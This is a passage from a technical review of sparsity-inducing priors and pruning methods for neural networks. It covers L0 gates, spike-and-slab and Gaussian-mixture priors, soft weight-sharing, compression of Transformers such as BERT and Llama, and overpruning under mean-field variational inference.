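Pruning raised the error from 1.6 to 1.8 or 1.9 per cent for the fully connected network and from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent for the convolutional one. The storage figures for soft weight-sharing are best-case guesses. In this comparison, variational dropout left about one and a half times as many weights in the fully connected network as its original paper reported, and twice as many in the convolutional one, so differences of that size between methods may come from tuning.

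Removing units compressed the convolutional network more than removing single weights, because storing the positions of the remaining weights cut variational dropout's compression factor from about 140 to 63. On the fully connected network, removing single weights still compressed more. Neither the horseshoe nor the log-uniform prior was clearly better than the other.

Louizos and colleagues also used the width of each weight's posterior to decide how many bits to store, putting Hinton and van Camp's idea into practice. Some layers needed only 5 bits per weight instead of the usual 32. On a larger image network, the log-uniform version reduced eight layers from 512 feature maps each to between 11 and 26. The error rose from 8.4 to 8.6 per cent, and the network ran 51 times as fast.

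### Counting weights with an L0 penalty

The L0 penalty adds a fixed amount $\lambda$ to the loss for every non-zero weight, whatever its size, so it doesn't shrink the weights in use. The two-Gaussian mixture approximates this with its fixed penalty of about 6 nats. Gradient descent can't minimise the L0 penalty directly because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this by multiplying each weight by a random gate and charging for the probability that the gate is open. To draw a gate, they:

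1. draw a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that favours the two ends and whose position $\log\alpha$ is learned (this $\alpha$ is not the dropout variance);
2. stretch the range to run from $-0.1$ to 1.1;
3. set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1.

The gate can therefore be exactly 0 or exactly 1, yet the probability that it is nonzero has a smooth formula. With their settings and $\log\alpha=0$, the gate is fully closed 17 per cent of the time, fully open 17 per cent of the time and partly open the rest of the time.

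The L0 penalty is linked to spike-and-slab priors through the variational objective. With a spike-and-slab prior and a posterior of the same form, the KL term for each weight is the KL divergence for its gate plus the probability that the gate is open times the KL divergence for the weight's value when the gate is open. Louizos and colleagues assume that this second divergence is always $\lambda$ nats, drop the gate's divergence and use a single value for each weight, which leaves the L0 objective. This is a strong assumption because it amounts to giving each weight its own prior, which adapts until the divergence is exactly $\lambda$. The penalty is thus related to spike-and-slab, but it has no distribution over the weights' values.

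In the experiments, each gate controlled a whole unit, with a penalty proportional to the number of weights in that unit's group. The fully connected digit network shrank from 784, 300 and 100 units to 219, 214 and 100, with an error of 1.4 per cent. The last of these layers kept all its units because each had only ten outgoing weights and so incurred a small penalty. With a separate $\lambda$ for each layer, the network kept 266, 88 and 33 units, with an error of 1.8 per cent. This left 10 per cent of the weights, about the same fraction as with the horseshoe prior.

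On CIFAR-10, a large network with gates had an error of 3.83 per cent, compared with 3.89 per cent for dropout. The dropout figure came from an earlier paper, so the small gap means little. More recently, *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies the gates to networks that model how materials deform, where fewer parameters make the learned law easier to interpret.

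### What the theory requires of a narrow Gaussian

Statisticians judge a prior by how quickly its posterior approaches the truth. When the training answers are a true function plus noise, the posterior contracts at rate $\epsilon_n$ if, as the number of examples $n$ grows, nearly all its probability moves to networks whose outputs are within about $\epsilon_n$ of that function. Each class of functions has a fastest rate that a method can guarantee.

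Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that an exact spike with a Gaussian slab reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Besov spaces are broad classes of functions that can include jumps and can be smoother in some directions than in others. The rate is

$$\epsilon_n=n^{-s/(2s+1)}(\log n)^{3/2},\qquad \frac1s=\sum_j\frac1{s_j}$$

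where $s_j$ is the smoothness along input $j$. With ten inputs, each of smoothness 2, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.14}$. If the function is extremely smooth along nine of them, it shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-0.4}$, as though there were only one input.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a continuous prior, without an exact spike, achieves the same rate if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a weight larger than $K$ falls at least exponentially as $K$ grows.
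- The density stays high enough over the range of moderate weights that a good network needs.
- Almost all of the probability lies within $n^{-L}$ of zero, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers.

A mixture of a narrow and a broad Gaussian can meet all three, but only with extreme settings. Their construction gives the broad Gaussian a share of $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of weights, so on average one weight in the whole network comes from it. The narrow width must also be tiny. With two hidden layers and 50,000 examples, $n^{-L}$ is $4\times10^{-10}$, compared with a narrow width of 0.0025 in the worked example. For a network with 2.4 million weights, the penalty for leaving zero would be about 36 nats or more, instead of 6.

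Lee and colleagues concede that such a small share may be undesirable in practice. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the posterior under a milder mixture could still contract well. The proof doesn't cover the horseshoe, which has tails that are too heavy and puts too little probability close to zero. The result also applies to the exact posterior, which neither MAP training nor a mean-field approximation computes.

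### Sharing a budget among a unit's weights

The Dirichlet scale mixture of Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, from February 2026, combines shrinkage of whole units with shrinkage of single weights. For the weight from input $k$ to unit $j$,

$$w_{jk}\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2\lambda_j^2\,\xi_{jk}),\qquad \sum_k\xi_{jk}=1$$

The proportions $\xi_{jk}$, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, divide each unit's variance budget $\tau^2\lambda_j^2$ among its incoming weights. A small concentration parameter gives most of the budget to a few weights, while a large one gives equal shares, which turns the prior into a horseshoe on whole units.

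The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, with the posterior sampled by the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a refinement of the method Neal used. One task had ten inputs, only five of which affected the output, and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the root mean squared test error, averaged over five data sets.

| Prior | 100 examples | 100 examples, correlated inputs | 500 examples |
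|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.60 | 2.55 | 1.15 |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Dirichlet, half-Cauchy budget | 2.36 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| Dirichlet, Student's t budget | 1.89 | 1.52 | 1.11 |

All three sparse priors beat the Gaussian when data were scarce, and the gap nearly closed with 500 examples. The choice among the sparse priors mattered less, and the half-Cauchy version did worse than the plain regularised horseshoe at 100 examples.

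The priors differed more clearly under pruning. On a data set of 4,177 abalone shells, where the task is to predict age from size and weight, the half-Cauchy version kept its accuracy until about 90 per cent of the network's weights were removed. The Gaussian and the regularised horseshoe began to lose accuracy at 40 to 50 per cent. The abalone measurements are strongly correlated. On the simulated task, which has independent inputs, the three sparse priors tolerated pruning about equally well.

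The competition between weights seems to help pruning more than prediction. When Arnstad and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet shares with independent ones, predictions barely changed, but the networks used more effective parameters. They didn't compare their prior with a two-Gaussian mixture or an exact spike.

### Sampling exact zeros

The sticky samplers of October 2026, from much of the same group in Oslo, deal with the exact spike directly. In the simplest version, called ZigZag, every weight moves at constant speed and reverses direction at random, more often when it is moving towards less probable values. If $p(0)$ is the slab's density at zero and $\pi_b$ is the prior probability that the weight is in use, a weight that reaches zero stays there for an average time of

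$$\frac{1-\pi_b}{\pi_b\,p(0)}$$

For a unit Gaussian slab, this is 2.5 units of time when $\pi_b=0.5$ and 23 when $\pi_b=0.1$. The sampler passes from one sparse network to another whenever a weight stops or starts, so it never has to compare the $10^{90}$ networks one by one.

Arnstad and colleagues predicted Boston house prices with networks of 752 and 5,852 parameters. The table gives the root mean squared test error over five random splits of the data, with standard errors.

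| Method | Small network: weights at zero | Test error | Larger network: weights at zero | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, Gaussian prior | none | 2.86 ± 0.22 | none | 2.73 ± 0.20 |
| Sticky ZigZag, $\pi_b=0.3$ | 67% | 2.97 ± 0.23 | 69% | 2.90 ± 0.24 |
| Sticky ZigZag, $\pi_b=0.1$ | 86% | 3.07 ± 0.25 | 89% | 2.99 ± 0.24 |
| Mean-field approximation, $\pi_b=0.3$ | 86% | 3.27 ± 0.24 | 88% | 3.62 ± 0.28 |

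Sparsity reduced accuracy slightly here, though the differences between the sampled posteriors are small compared with the variation between splits. The mean-field approximation used the same prior as the second row, but it zeroed many more weights and predicted worse. This suggests that an approximation can change a prior's effect as much as changing the settings does.

The share of zeros in the samples is close to the prior probability of a zero, which is 70 per cent for $\pi_b=0.3$ and 90 per cent for $\pi_b=0.1$. The overall sparsity on this problem therefore mostly reflects the choice of $\pi_b$ rather than the data.

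On MNIST, exact zeros helped in a different way, by reducing the noise from weights that the training data give no information about. Some pixels are blank in every training image, so the weights attached to them keep their prior distribution. Under a Gaussian prior, all of these weights are non-zero, and they add noise to the output when those pixels are not blank in a test image. Under the spike-and-slab prior, only 5 per cent were non-zero, and the sampled networks handled noisy images clearly better than those with a Gaussian prior, though still worse than an ordinary trained network. The sticky sampler set 92 to 98 per cent of the weights to zero, with accuracy within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary training.

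These MNIST runs started from an already pruned network, and Arnstad and colleagues don't expect them to have converged. Speed is the main obstacle. On the housing data, even the version without sticking needed about 20 times as many gradient calculations as NUTS to estimate the noise level equally well on the small network, and 50 times as many on the larger one.

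## Do mixture priors compress modern networks?

Mixture priors do compress modern networks, but the best results come from networks that are small by today's standards. On a Transformer with 180 million weights, a narrow-and-broad prior kept more accuracy than an L2 penalty at the same level of pruning. The schedule for removing weights mattered about as much as the prior.

Compression can mean pruning, which sets weights to zero, or quantization, which restricts them to a short list of shared values. With sixteen values, each weight needs a 4-bit code instead of the usual 32 bits. A mixture of two Gaussians centred at zero helps only with pruning, while a mixture whose means can move helps with both.

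### Making weights share a few values

Ullrich, Meeds and Welling revived soft weight-sharing in 2017, 25 years after Nowlan and Hinton, to shrink networks that were already trained. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* describes this procedure:

1. Train a network as usual.
2. Cover the range of its weights with 17 Gaussians. One has its mean fixed at zero and a proportion of 0.999, and the other 16 start evenly spaced.
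3. Retrain the weights together with the mixture, multiplying the prior's penalty by 0.005.
4. Merge Gaussians that have become nearly identical, then set each weight to the mean of the Gaussian most responsible for it.
5. Store a short code for each non-zero weight, along with its distance from the previous one.

In a convolutional digit network, about six of the 17 Gaussians were still distinct at the end of training. The table compares the results with those of Song Han and colleagues, who pruned small weights, clustered the rest and compressed the codes in separate steps.

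| Network | Method | Error before and after (%) | Weights left | Times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Separate steps | 1.64, 1.58 | 8.0% | 40 |
| Fully connected, digits | Soft weight-sharing | 1.89, 1.94 | 4.3% | 64 |
| Convolutional, digits | Separate steps | 0.80, 0.74 | 8.0% | 39 |
| Convolutional, digits | Soft weight-sharing | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.5% | 162 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | Soft weight-sharing | 6.48, 8.50 | 6.6% | 45 |

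The convolutional network, compressed 162-fold, uses roughly 40 bits for each remaining weight. Encoding the weight's value takes at most 4 or 5 of those bits, so nearly all the space is used to store positions. Sharing values more tightly would therefore save little space in this network.

The ResNet, a deep convolutional image classifier with 2.7 million weights, made almost a third more errors after compression. The method was too slow to give usable results for a network with 138 million weights, because every training step evaluates the whole mixture at every weight. Ullrich and colleagues suggested estimating the prior's gradient from a random sample of weights, but had not tried it.

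The paper has no experiment that separates the effect of the prior from the way training applies it. The mixture's learning rate clearly mattered, since the authors call it very sensitive. They also ran an automatic search over 13 settings and found little connection between the settings of the best runs.

*Soft Quantization* (Bernstein, Di Carlo and Schwab, 2026) makes weights share values without a mixture prior. During retraining, any two weights in the same layer attract each other if they are closer than a distance $d$, and the penalty for such a pair is $|w_i-w_j|-d$. The attraction has constant strength, like that of an L1 penalty, but it pulls weights toward each other instead of toward zero. Clusters form within a few epochs. The method has two settings for the whole network, the strength of the attraction and its range.

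The paper doesn't call this penalty a prior. One could read it as the negative logarithm of a density over all the weights of a layer, but the weights would not be independent under that density. The density would also be improper, as with weight elimination, because the penalty is flat once the weights are far apart.

On a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, many settings of soft quantization gave higher accuracy with fewer bits than a simple 4-bit method that sorts the trained weights into bins. One of the compressed networks used 3.79 bits per weight. Some of the gain may come from retraining, because soft quantization retrained the network for 30 epochs and the simple method involved no further training. The paper does not compare soft quantization with soft weight-sharing.

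### The standard that pruning priors have to beat

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. In its gradual form, it removes a few at a time during training and lets a removed weight return if the loss pushes it away from zero. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared gradual pruning with variational dropout and the L0 penalty in more than 4,000 runs on two large tasks.

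The first task was English-to-German translation with a Transformer. The L0 penalty and variational dropout gave the best models at low and middle sparsity, but magnitude pruning did best at high sparsity. It also trained 1.24 times as fast as the L0 penalty and 1.65 times as fast as variational dropout. It achieved these results even though it removed the same share of weights from every layer, while the other two methods could learn which layers to prune more heavily.

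The second task was classifying ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, which got 76.69 per cent right without pruning. Variational dropout and magnitude pruning did about equally well at most sparsity levels, and variational dropout did better at the highest. In hundreds of runs with the L0 penalty, the network either kept its accuracy and all its weights, or lost weights and did little better than guessing. One reason is that a gate closed for 10 per cent of training steps can still be open in the final network, so sparsity during training may not carry over.

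According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), tuning the schedule and the share removed from each layer brought magnitude pruning to 76.52 per cent accuracy with 80 per cent of the weights removed, and 75.2 per cent with 90 per cent removed. A later method reached 76.6 and 75.7 per cent at the same levels. With 80 per cent removed, magnitude pruning came within 0.2 points of the full network without any sparse prior, so the schedule accounted for the result on this task. But Gale and colleagues did not test a two-Gaussian prior.

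### Pruning once, at the crossover

Most of the support for using the two-Gaussian prior in deep networks comes from work at Purdue University. In *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, Sun, Song and Liang (2021) train a full network with this prior, then prune the weights whose magnitude is below the point where the two Gaussians cross, at which the estimated inclusion probability is one half. They repeat the procedure from several random starts and keep the sparse network with the highest evidence.

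They prove that, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on networks that predict like the true one and the procedure finds the right connections. The resulting network has at most on the order of $n/\log n$ connections for $n$ examples, which is about 4,600 for 50,000 examples, up to a constant factor.

The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers, 266,610 parameters, 50,000 examples and a broad Gaussian of width 1, the theorem requires the narrow Gaussian's width to be at most about $3\times10^{-28}$, again up to a constant. Researchers who use the method typically end training with a narrow width between 0.0003 and 0.003. The theorem therefore supports the form of the prior more than it supports the widths they use.

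In experiments, the method matched the best accuracy of its time with about as many parameters as competing methods. The same group reports that the method achieved the best results to date in pruning small ResNets and recurrent networks.

Saha, Liu and Liang (2024), in *Efficient Model Compression for Bayesian Neural Networks*, learn the inclusion probability during variational training instead of computing it afterwards. Each weight has a Gaussian posterior and, independently, a probability $p_i$ of belonging to the broad Gaussian. The resulting penalty is the same as Hinton and van Camp's 1993 bound for a mixture, with $p_i$ in place of their $r_i$, so the best $p_i$ can be computed directly from the mean and width of the weight's posterior.

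Inclusion probabilities are misleading for some useless weights. A weight whose posterior has settled at the broad Gaussian's width gets an inclusion probability of almost one, although pruning by signal-to-noise ratio would remove it. Saha and colleagues report that pruned networks generalised better in all their experiments, which used fully connected networks.

In *BMRS*, Wright, Igel and Selvan (2024) also avoid a hand-set threshold, but they don't use a mixture. They train with a broad prior on a random multiplier for each unit, then calculate whether the evidence would be higher under a prior concentrated near zero. If so, they remove the unit. For a single weight with a Gaussian prior, this test is the same as comparing a spike at exactly zero with a slab when both have equal prior probability.

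### Adding a schedule for Transformers

*Magnitude Pruning of Large Pretrained Transformer Models with a Mixture Gaussian Prior*, by Zhang, Sun and Liang, gives several reasons why pruning once at the crossover did not work well on large pretrained models.

The older method, prior annealing, has to reach a target sparsity through the prior's settings. It sets the starting width of the narrow Gaussian so that its crossover with the broad one lies above the magnitudes of, say, 90 per cent of the pretrained weights, which then shrink as the Gaussian narrows. Which weights are removed therefore depends heavily on their sizes before training on the new task, and a weight that turns out to matter has little chance to recover. The retraining afterwards also needs its own learning rate and batch size, and tuning these takes a lot of compute on a large model.

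Zhang, Sun and Liang keep the prior fixed and leave the sparsity to a schedule. After a warm-up, during which the prior's strength rises from zero to its full value, the share of zeros at step $t$ is

$$v_t=v_{\text{end}}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{t-t_i}{t_f-t_i}\right)^3\right]$$

between steps $t_i$ and $t_f$. Half-way through, the network already has 87.5 per cent of its final zeros. At regular intervals the method keeps the largest weights and sets the others to zero. The prior has no pull at exactly zero, so in the next step only the training loss acts on a removed weight, and a strong enough push can bring it back.

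Under this prior, only one weight in ten million comes from the broad Gaussian, whose variance is 0.05 or 0.1. The narrow Gaussian has a variance of $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-10}$. With variances of 0.1 and $10^{-10}$, the formulas from the worked example give a crossover at 0.00007 and a penalty of about 26 nats for leaving zero.

Taken literally, this prior favours setting all the prunable weights to zero. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 85 million of them. With 90 per cent set to zero, the prior's penalty would be about 225 million nats, while guessing all 393,000 of the largest task's training labels at random would give a loss of only 432,000 nats. Training doesn't reach the all-zero solution because gradient descent follows only the local slope, and most pretrained weights are far above 0.00007 in magnitude. The pruning schedule therefore determines how many weights are removed,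 and the prior mainly holds small and recently removed weights near zero unless the loss pushes them away strongly.

The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on four language tasks, with plain gradual magnitude pruning for comparison. The tasks are to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2).

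| Task | Unpruned | 80% zeros, magnitude | 80% zeros, mixture prior | 90% zeros, magnitude | 90% zeros, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.6 | 81.5 | 83.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
| QQP | 91.5 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 78.8 | 90.4 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 80.7 | 90.8 |

The gaps are large, but the magnitude pruning scores come from an earlier paper rather than from new runs with the same tuning. PLATON, a method that ranks weights by their estimated effect on the loss, comes within 0.3 points of the mixture prior on every task at 90 per cent. The mixture prior's advantage over PLATON is that it stores no extra numbers per weight. PLATON stores three, which would take about 84 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion weights.

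A separate experiment on DeBERTaV3-base (180 million weights) gives better evidence about the prior. It compares prior annealing, the gradual schedule with an L2 penalty, and the gradual schedule with the mixture. MRPC, another paraphrase task, has only 3,700 training examples.

| Task and share of zeros | Mixture, pruned once | L2 penalty, gradual | Mixture, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 80% | 83.8 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
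| MNLI, 90% | 79.5 | 81.6 | 85.2 |
| SST-2, 80% | 90.1 | 91.5 | 93.2 |
| SST-2, 90% | 87.2 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| MRPC, 80% | 83.1 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| MRPC, 90% | 77.6 | 71.8 | 82.6 |

With the same pruning schedule, replacing the L2 penalty with the mixture adds 1.2 to 3.1 points when 80 per cent of weights are set to zero and 3.1 to 10.8 points at 90 per cent. Keeping a mixture but pruning gradually instead of all at once adds 2.4 to 3.4 points at 80 per cent and 3.0 to 5.7 at 90 per cent. The two changes help by about the same amount, except on MRPC at 90 per cent, where changing the prior helps more. On MNLI, gradual pruning with an ordinary L2 penalty beats the mixture with one-time pruning.

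The L2 penalty on a gradual schedule is close to what Gale and colleagues found hard to beat, so this is a real gain for the mixture prior. But the result comes from one group, and a badly chosen L2 strength would exaggerate the gain.

A sparse prior can also make a network easier to prune, even without a pruning schedule. Arnstad and colleagues pruned their small regression networks only after sampling, and on simulated data the networks with a Gaussian prior lost accuracy markedly faster than those with sparse priors.

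### Zeros and shared values together

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SQS*, prune and quantize in one training run. Their prior is a spike-and-slab with a single Gaussian as the slab. The mixture of many Gaussians is in the variational posterior:

$$q(w_i)=\tilde\lambda_i\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_{ik}\,\mathcal N(w_i\mid\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)+(1-\tilde\lambda_i)\,\delta_0(w_i)$$

Here $\delta_0$ puts all its probability on zero, $\tilde\lambda_i$ is the probability of keeping weight $i$, and $\phi_{ik}$ is the probability that a kept weight takes the shared value $\mu_k$. The $\mu_k$ are learned much as in soft weight-sharing, but each layer has its own set. To make predictions, the method samples several quantized networks and averages their outputs.

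The user chooses how many weights to keep, and the method gradually removes the weights with the lowest $\tilde\lambda_i$. As with the Transformer method, the prior influences which weights are removed but not how many.

The table compares SQS with DGMS, an earlier method that also fits a Gaussian mixture to the weights, and AWQ, which quantizes a language model without training it. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

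| Network and task | Method | Weights left | Times smaller | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | DGMS | 56% | 29 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | SQS | 50% | 32 | 1.47 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | DGMS | 52% | 31 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | SQS | 50% | 32 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, SST-2 | AWQ | 100% | 8 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, SST-2 | SQS | 25% | 21 | 1.48 |
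| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights, SST-2 | AWQ | 100% | 8 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights, SST-2 | SQS | 50% | 11 | 2.46 |

On the ResNets, SQS performed slightly better or slightly worse than DGMS. On the two language models, DGMS lost 47 to 51 points, while SQS lost far fewer.

SQS's compression figures leave out the storage needed for the positions of the remaining weights, as do those of the pruning methods it cites. When half the weights are zero, recording these positions takes about one bit per original weight. A second table in the paper counts this storage and gives the ResNet-56 result as 17 times smaller instead of 32, with the same accuracy. Counted the same way, the Llama model would be about 14 times smaller and the Qwen model about 8 times. On Qwen, SQS would then have no advantage over AWQ, which kept all the weights and lost less accuracy.

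Wang and colleagues also tested the prior directly, by compressing a ResNet-18 that scored 79.26 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Both versions used 16 shared values per layer.

| Weights left | Accuracy lost, Gaussian prior | Accuracy lost, spike-and-slab prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.51 | 3.12 |
| 40% | 5.60 | 3.21 |
| 30% | 11.42 | 5.54 |
| 20% | 44.04 | 5.59 |

The schedule doesn't explain this gap, which grows from about 1.4 points to 38 as the network gets sparser. But the experiment changes the posterior as well as the prior. The Gaussian version replaces the posterior's spike at zero with a broad Gaussian, so a weight marked for removal doesn't settle at zero before the method deletes it. The comparison shows that some concentration at zero helps when most weights must be removed, but not whether an exact spike is better than a narrow Gaussian.

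The language models' layers contain a few very large weights, and SQS gives these their own groups of shared values. With groups of equal width instead, the accuracy loss on Qwen rose from 2.46 to 5.40 points.

Wang and colleagues trained both language models on SST-2 before compressing them, and found that skipping this step made the results much worse. The scores are therefore for models specialised in classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and the researchers did not test whether the models kept their other abilities.

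## Why do variational networks switch off units or underfit?

Variational networks switch off units because the KL term is zero for a weight whose distribution equals the prior and grows with each weight that the data constrain. If a unit's outgoing weight is close to zero, its incoming weights no longer affect the output and can all return to the prior. When this reduces the KL term by more than the unit improves the fit, the network with the lowest total loss leaves the unit out, even if that network predicts worse. Treating all the weights as independent makes this worse because it overstates the KL term for weights that depend on each other.

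### What it costs to use a unit

Take a unit with 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all under a unit Gaussian prior. In the one-weight example, with curvature $a$ and best value $c$, the lowest total of expected loss and KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\log(1+a)+\frac{a\,c^2}{2(1+a)}$$

Suppose every weight has a best value of 1 when the unit is in use, and the loss has a curvature of 99 in each incoming weight and 999 in the outgoing one. When the unit is off, the outgoing weight's best value is 0 and the incoming weights have no effect on the loss.

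| | 13 incoming weights (nats) | Outgoing weight (nats) | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in use | 36.4 | 4.0 | 40.3 |
| Unit switched off | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The unit is worth using only if it lowers the training loss by more than 37 nats. Under MAP training with the same prior, the threshold would be about 7 nats.

With 100 training examples, saving 37 nats requires cutting the mean squared error by more than half. With 10,000 examples, the curvatures are about 100 times as high, which raises the threshold to 67 nats, but a 1.3 per cent cut in the error is enough to reach it. Networks trained on small data sets should therefore lose the most units.

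The worked example's two-Gaussian prior doesn't help, because it lets the outgoing weight settle in the narrow Gaussian with little penalty, which raises the threshold from 37 to about 41 nats.

### Overpruning on small data sets

Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, found this pattern in a network with 50 hidden units that predicted Boston house prices. After training, 39 of the units had an outgoing weight tightly concentrated near zero and incoming weights whose distributions exactly matched the prior. The fit to the training data improved at first and then worsened, a sign of underfitting.

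A poor optimiser might have caused this, so they also ran a test in which the true weights were known. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used the network to generate 5, 25 or 100 examples, and started training with very narrow weight distributions centred on the true weights. Training still switched off many of the units, though fewer when there were more examples. The variational objective itself must therefore favour the smaller network.

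The effect on predictions is less clear. Trippe and Turner compared three kinds of Gaussian posterior on six small regression problems. The table gives the average log probability of the test answers in nats, with standard errors. Higher values are better.

| Data set | Independent, learned widths | Independent, fixed widths | Correlated within each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | -2.62 ± 0.06 | -2.54 ± 0.07 | -2.89 ± 0.03 |
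| Concrete | -3.00 ± 0.03 | -3.07 ± 0.03 | -3.24 ± 0.01 |
| Energy | -0.57 ± 0.04 | -0.58 ± 0.03 | -1.16 ± 0.03 |
| Power | -2.79 ± 0.01 | -2.78 ± 0.01 | -2.83 ± 0.01 |
| Wine | -0.97 ± 0.01 | -0.95 ± 0.02 | -0.98 ± 0.01 |
| Yacht | -1.00 ± 0.10 | -0.70 ± 0.08 | -2.26 ± 0.02 |

A network with fixed widths can't switch units off, because the outgoing weights can't become narrow. Fixed widths did clearly better than learned widths only on the yacht data. The correlated posterior did worst, although it can represent everything the other two can. Trippe and Turner couldn't reduce its gradient noise with the trick they used for the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

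### Lost units and useful sparsity

Trippe and Turner suspect that overpruning also explains the heavy pruning reported for Bayes by Backprop and variational dropout. Deleting 98 per cent of a network's weights without much harm shows that the trained network wasn't using them, but a network that did use them might have predicted better.

Comparing the pruned network with one that kept its units shows whether pruning did harm. On the Boston data the fit worsened as units disappeared, so losing them was harmful. Before the digit network lost 98 per cent of its weights, its error was slightly lower than dropout's, so any harm there must have been small. When the training labels were random, variational dropout correctly removed everything.

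With five training examples, the exact posterior leaves most outgoing weights uncertain, whereas the approximate posterior of an overpruned network concentrates them near zero. A spike-and-slab posterior can represent this uncertainty because a weight can be in use in some samples and zero in others, but a single Gaussian per weight has to settle on one or the other.

### Very wide networks ignore the data

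Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that as the hidden layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior, whatever the data. The theorem applies to fully connected networks of any depth with a unit Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise in the targets. Each layer's output is divided by the square root of its width, and the activation function must be odd ($\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$), as tanh is.

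The proof weighs the price of moving the predictions against the most that training could gain. For one hidden layer of $M$ units and an input $x$ with $D$ components, the average prediction satisfies

$$|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]|\;\le\;\tfrac23\sqrt{\frac{1+\|x\|^2/D}{M}}\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

If $\|x\|^2/D=1$, an average prediction of 1 needs a KL divergence of at least 11 nats at a width of 100, 106 nats at 10,000 and 1,061 nats at a million. The largest possible reduction in training loss depends on the data, not the width, so in a wide enough network the required KL divergence exceeds that reduction.

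Odd activation functions matter because they make a hidden unit's average output zero under the prior, so training has to shift the incoming and outgoing weights together. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average output. Shifting each of the $M$ outgoing means by $1/\sqrt M$ then moves the prediction by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, and adds only half a nat in total to the KL divergence from the prior. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a data set that a very wide ReLU network does fit. On their other data sets, ReLU networks still fitted worse as they got wider.

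The theorem is of little use for networks of ordinary size, because its guarantee needs the width to grow faster than $N^{L+1}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $L$ the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 1,000 examples, the network would need well over a million units. In practice the effect appears at smaller widths. Tanh networks more than about 1,000 units wide, trained on two points at -1 and 1, gave average predictions within roughly 0.01 of the prior's average of zero. On two real data sets, the test error also rose with width.

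The exact posterior does not have this problem. It approaches a Gaussian process, a standard model for smooth functions, which fits the data.

### What the independence assumption discards

Suppose the unit's 13 inputs all carry the same signal, so that the data determine only the sum of the incoming weights. A posterior with correlations can let individual weights vary widely as long as their sum stays fixed, but an independent posterior has to narrow the distribution of every weight. If the curvature is 99 for each weight, and we leave out the contribution of the means, the correlated posterior adds 3.6 nats to the variational loss and the independent one adds 29.9. Most of the increase under the independent posterior therefore comes from assuming that the weights are independent.

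The same mismatch affects predictions. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. They prove that, with a Gaussian prior of equal width for every weight, the independent posterior's predictions at the training inputs are on average at least as uncertain as the exact posterior's. But its predictions are too confident on average when test inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction.

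An extreme case is data that vary along only one direction, shared equally by all the inputs. If the prior variance is 1 and the exact posterior variance along that direction is 0.01, the independent posterior's variance there is 0.02 with two weights but 0.91 with 1,024 weights. The latter is close to the prior variance, as if the network had learned almost nothing. Odgers and colleagues saw a similar effect in small neural networks, where one 512 units wide was much less certain about a simple curve than one 16 units wide. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

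*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported the opposite error between clusters of data, where mean-field networks stay too confident. It also found that a version of MacKay's Gaussian approximation with linearised predictions does far better there. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) then proved a limit for mean-field ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Suppose two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third lies between them, closer to the origin than either. The variance of the prediction at the third input can't exceed the sum of the variances at the other two. For example, if the two outer inputs lie in separate data clusters and the standard deviation is 0.1 at each, it is at most about 0.14 at the input between them.

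The limit arises because the weights are independent. The variances that the outgoing weights contribute add up, and without negative correlations the total cannot be small at both clusters and large between them. No prior, including a mixture, can remove this limit.

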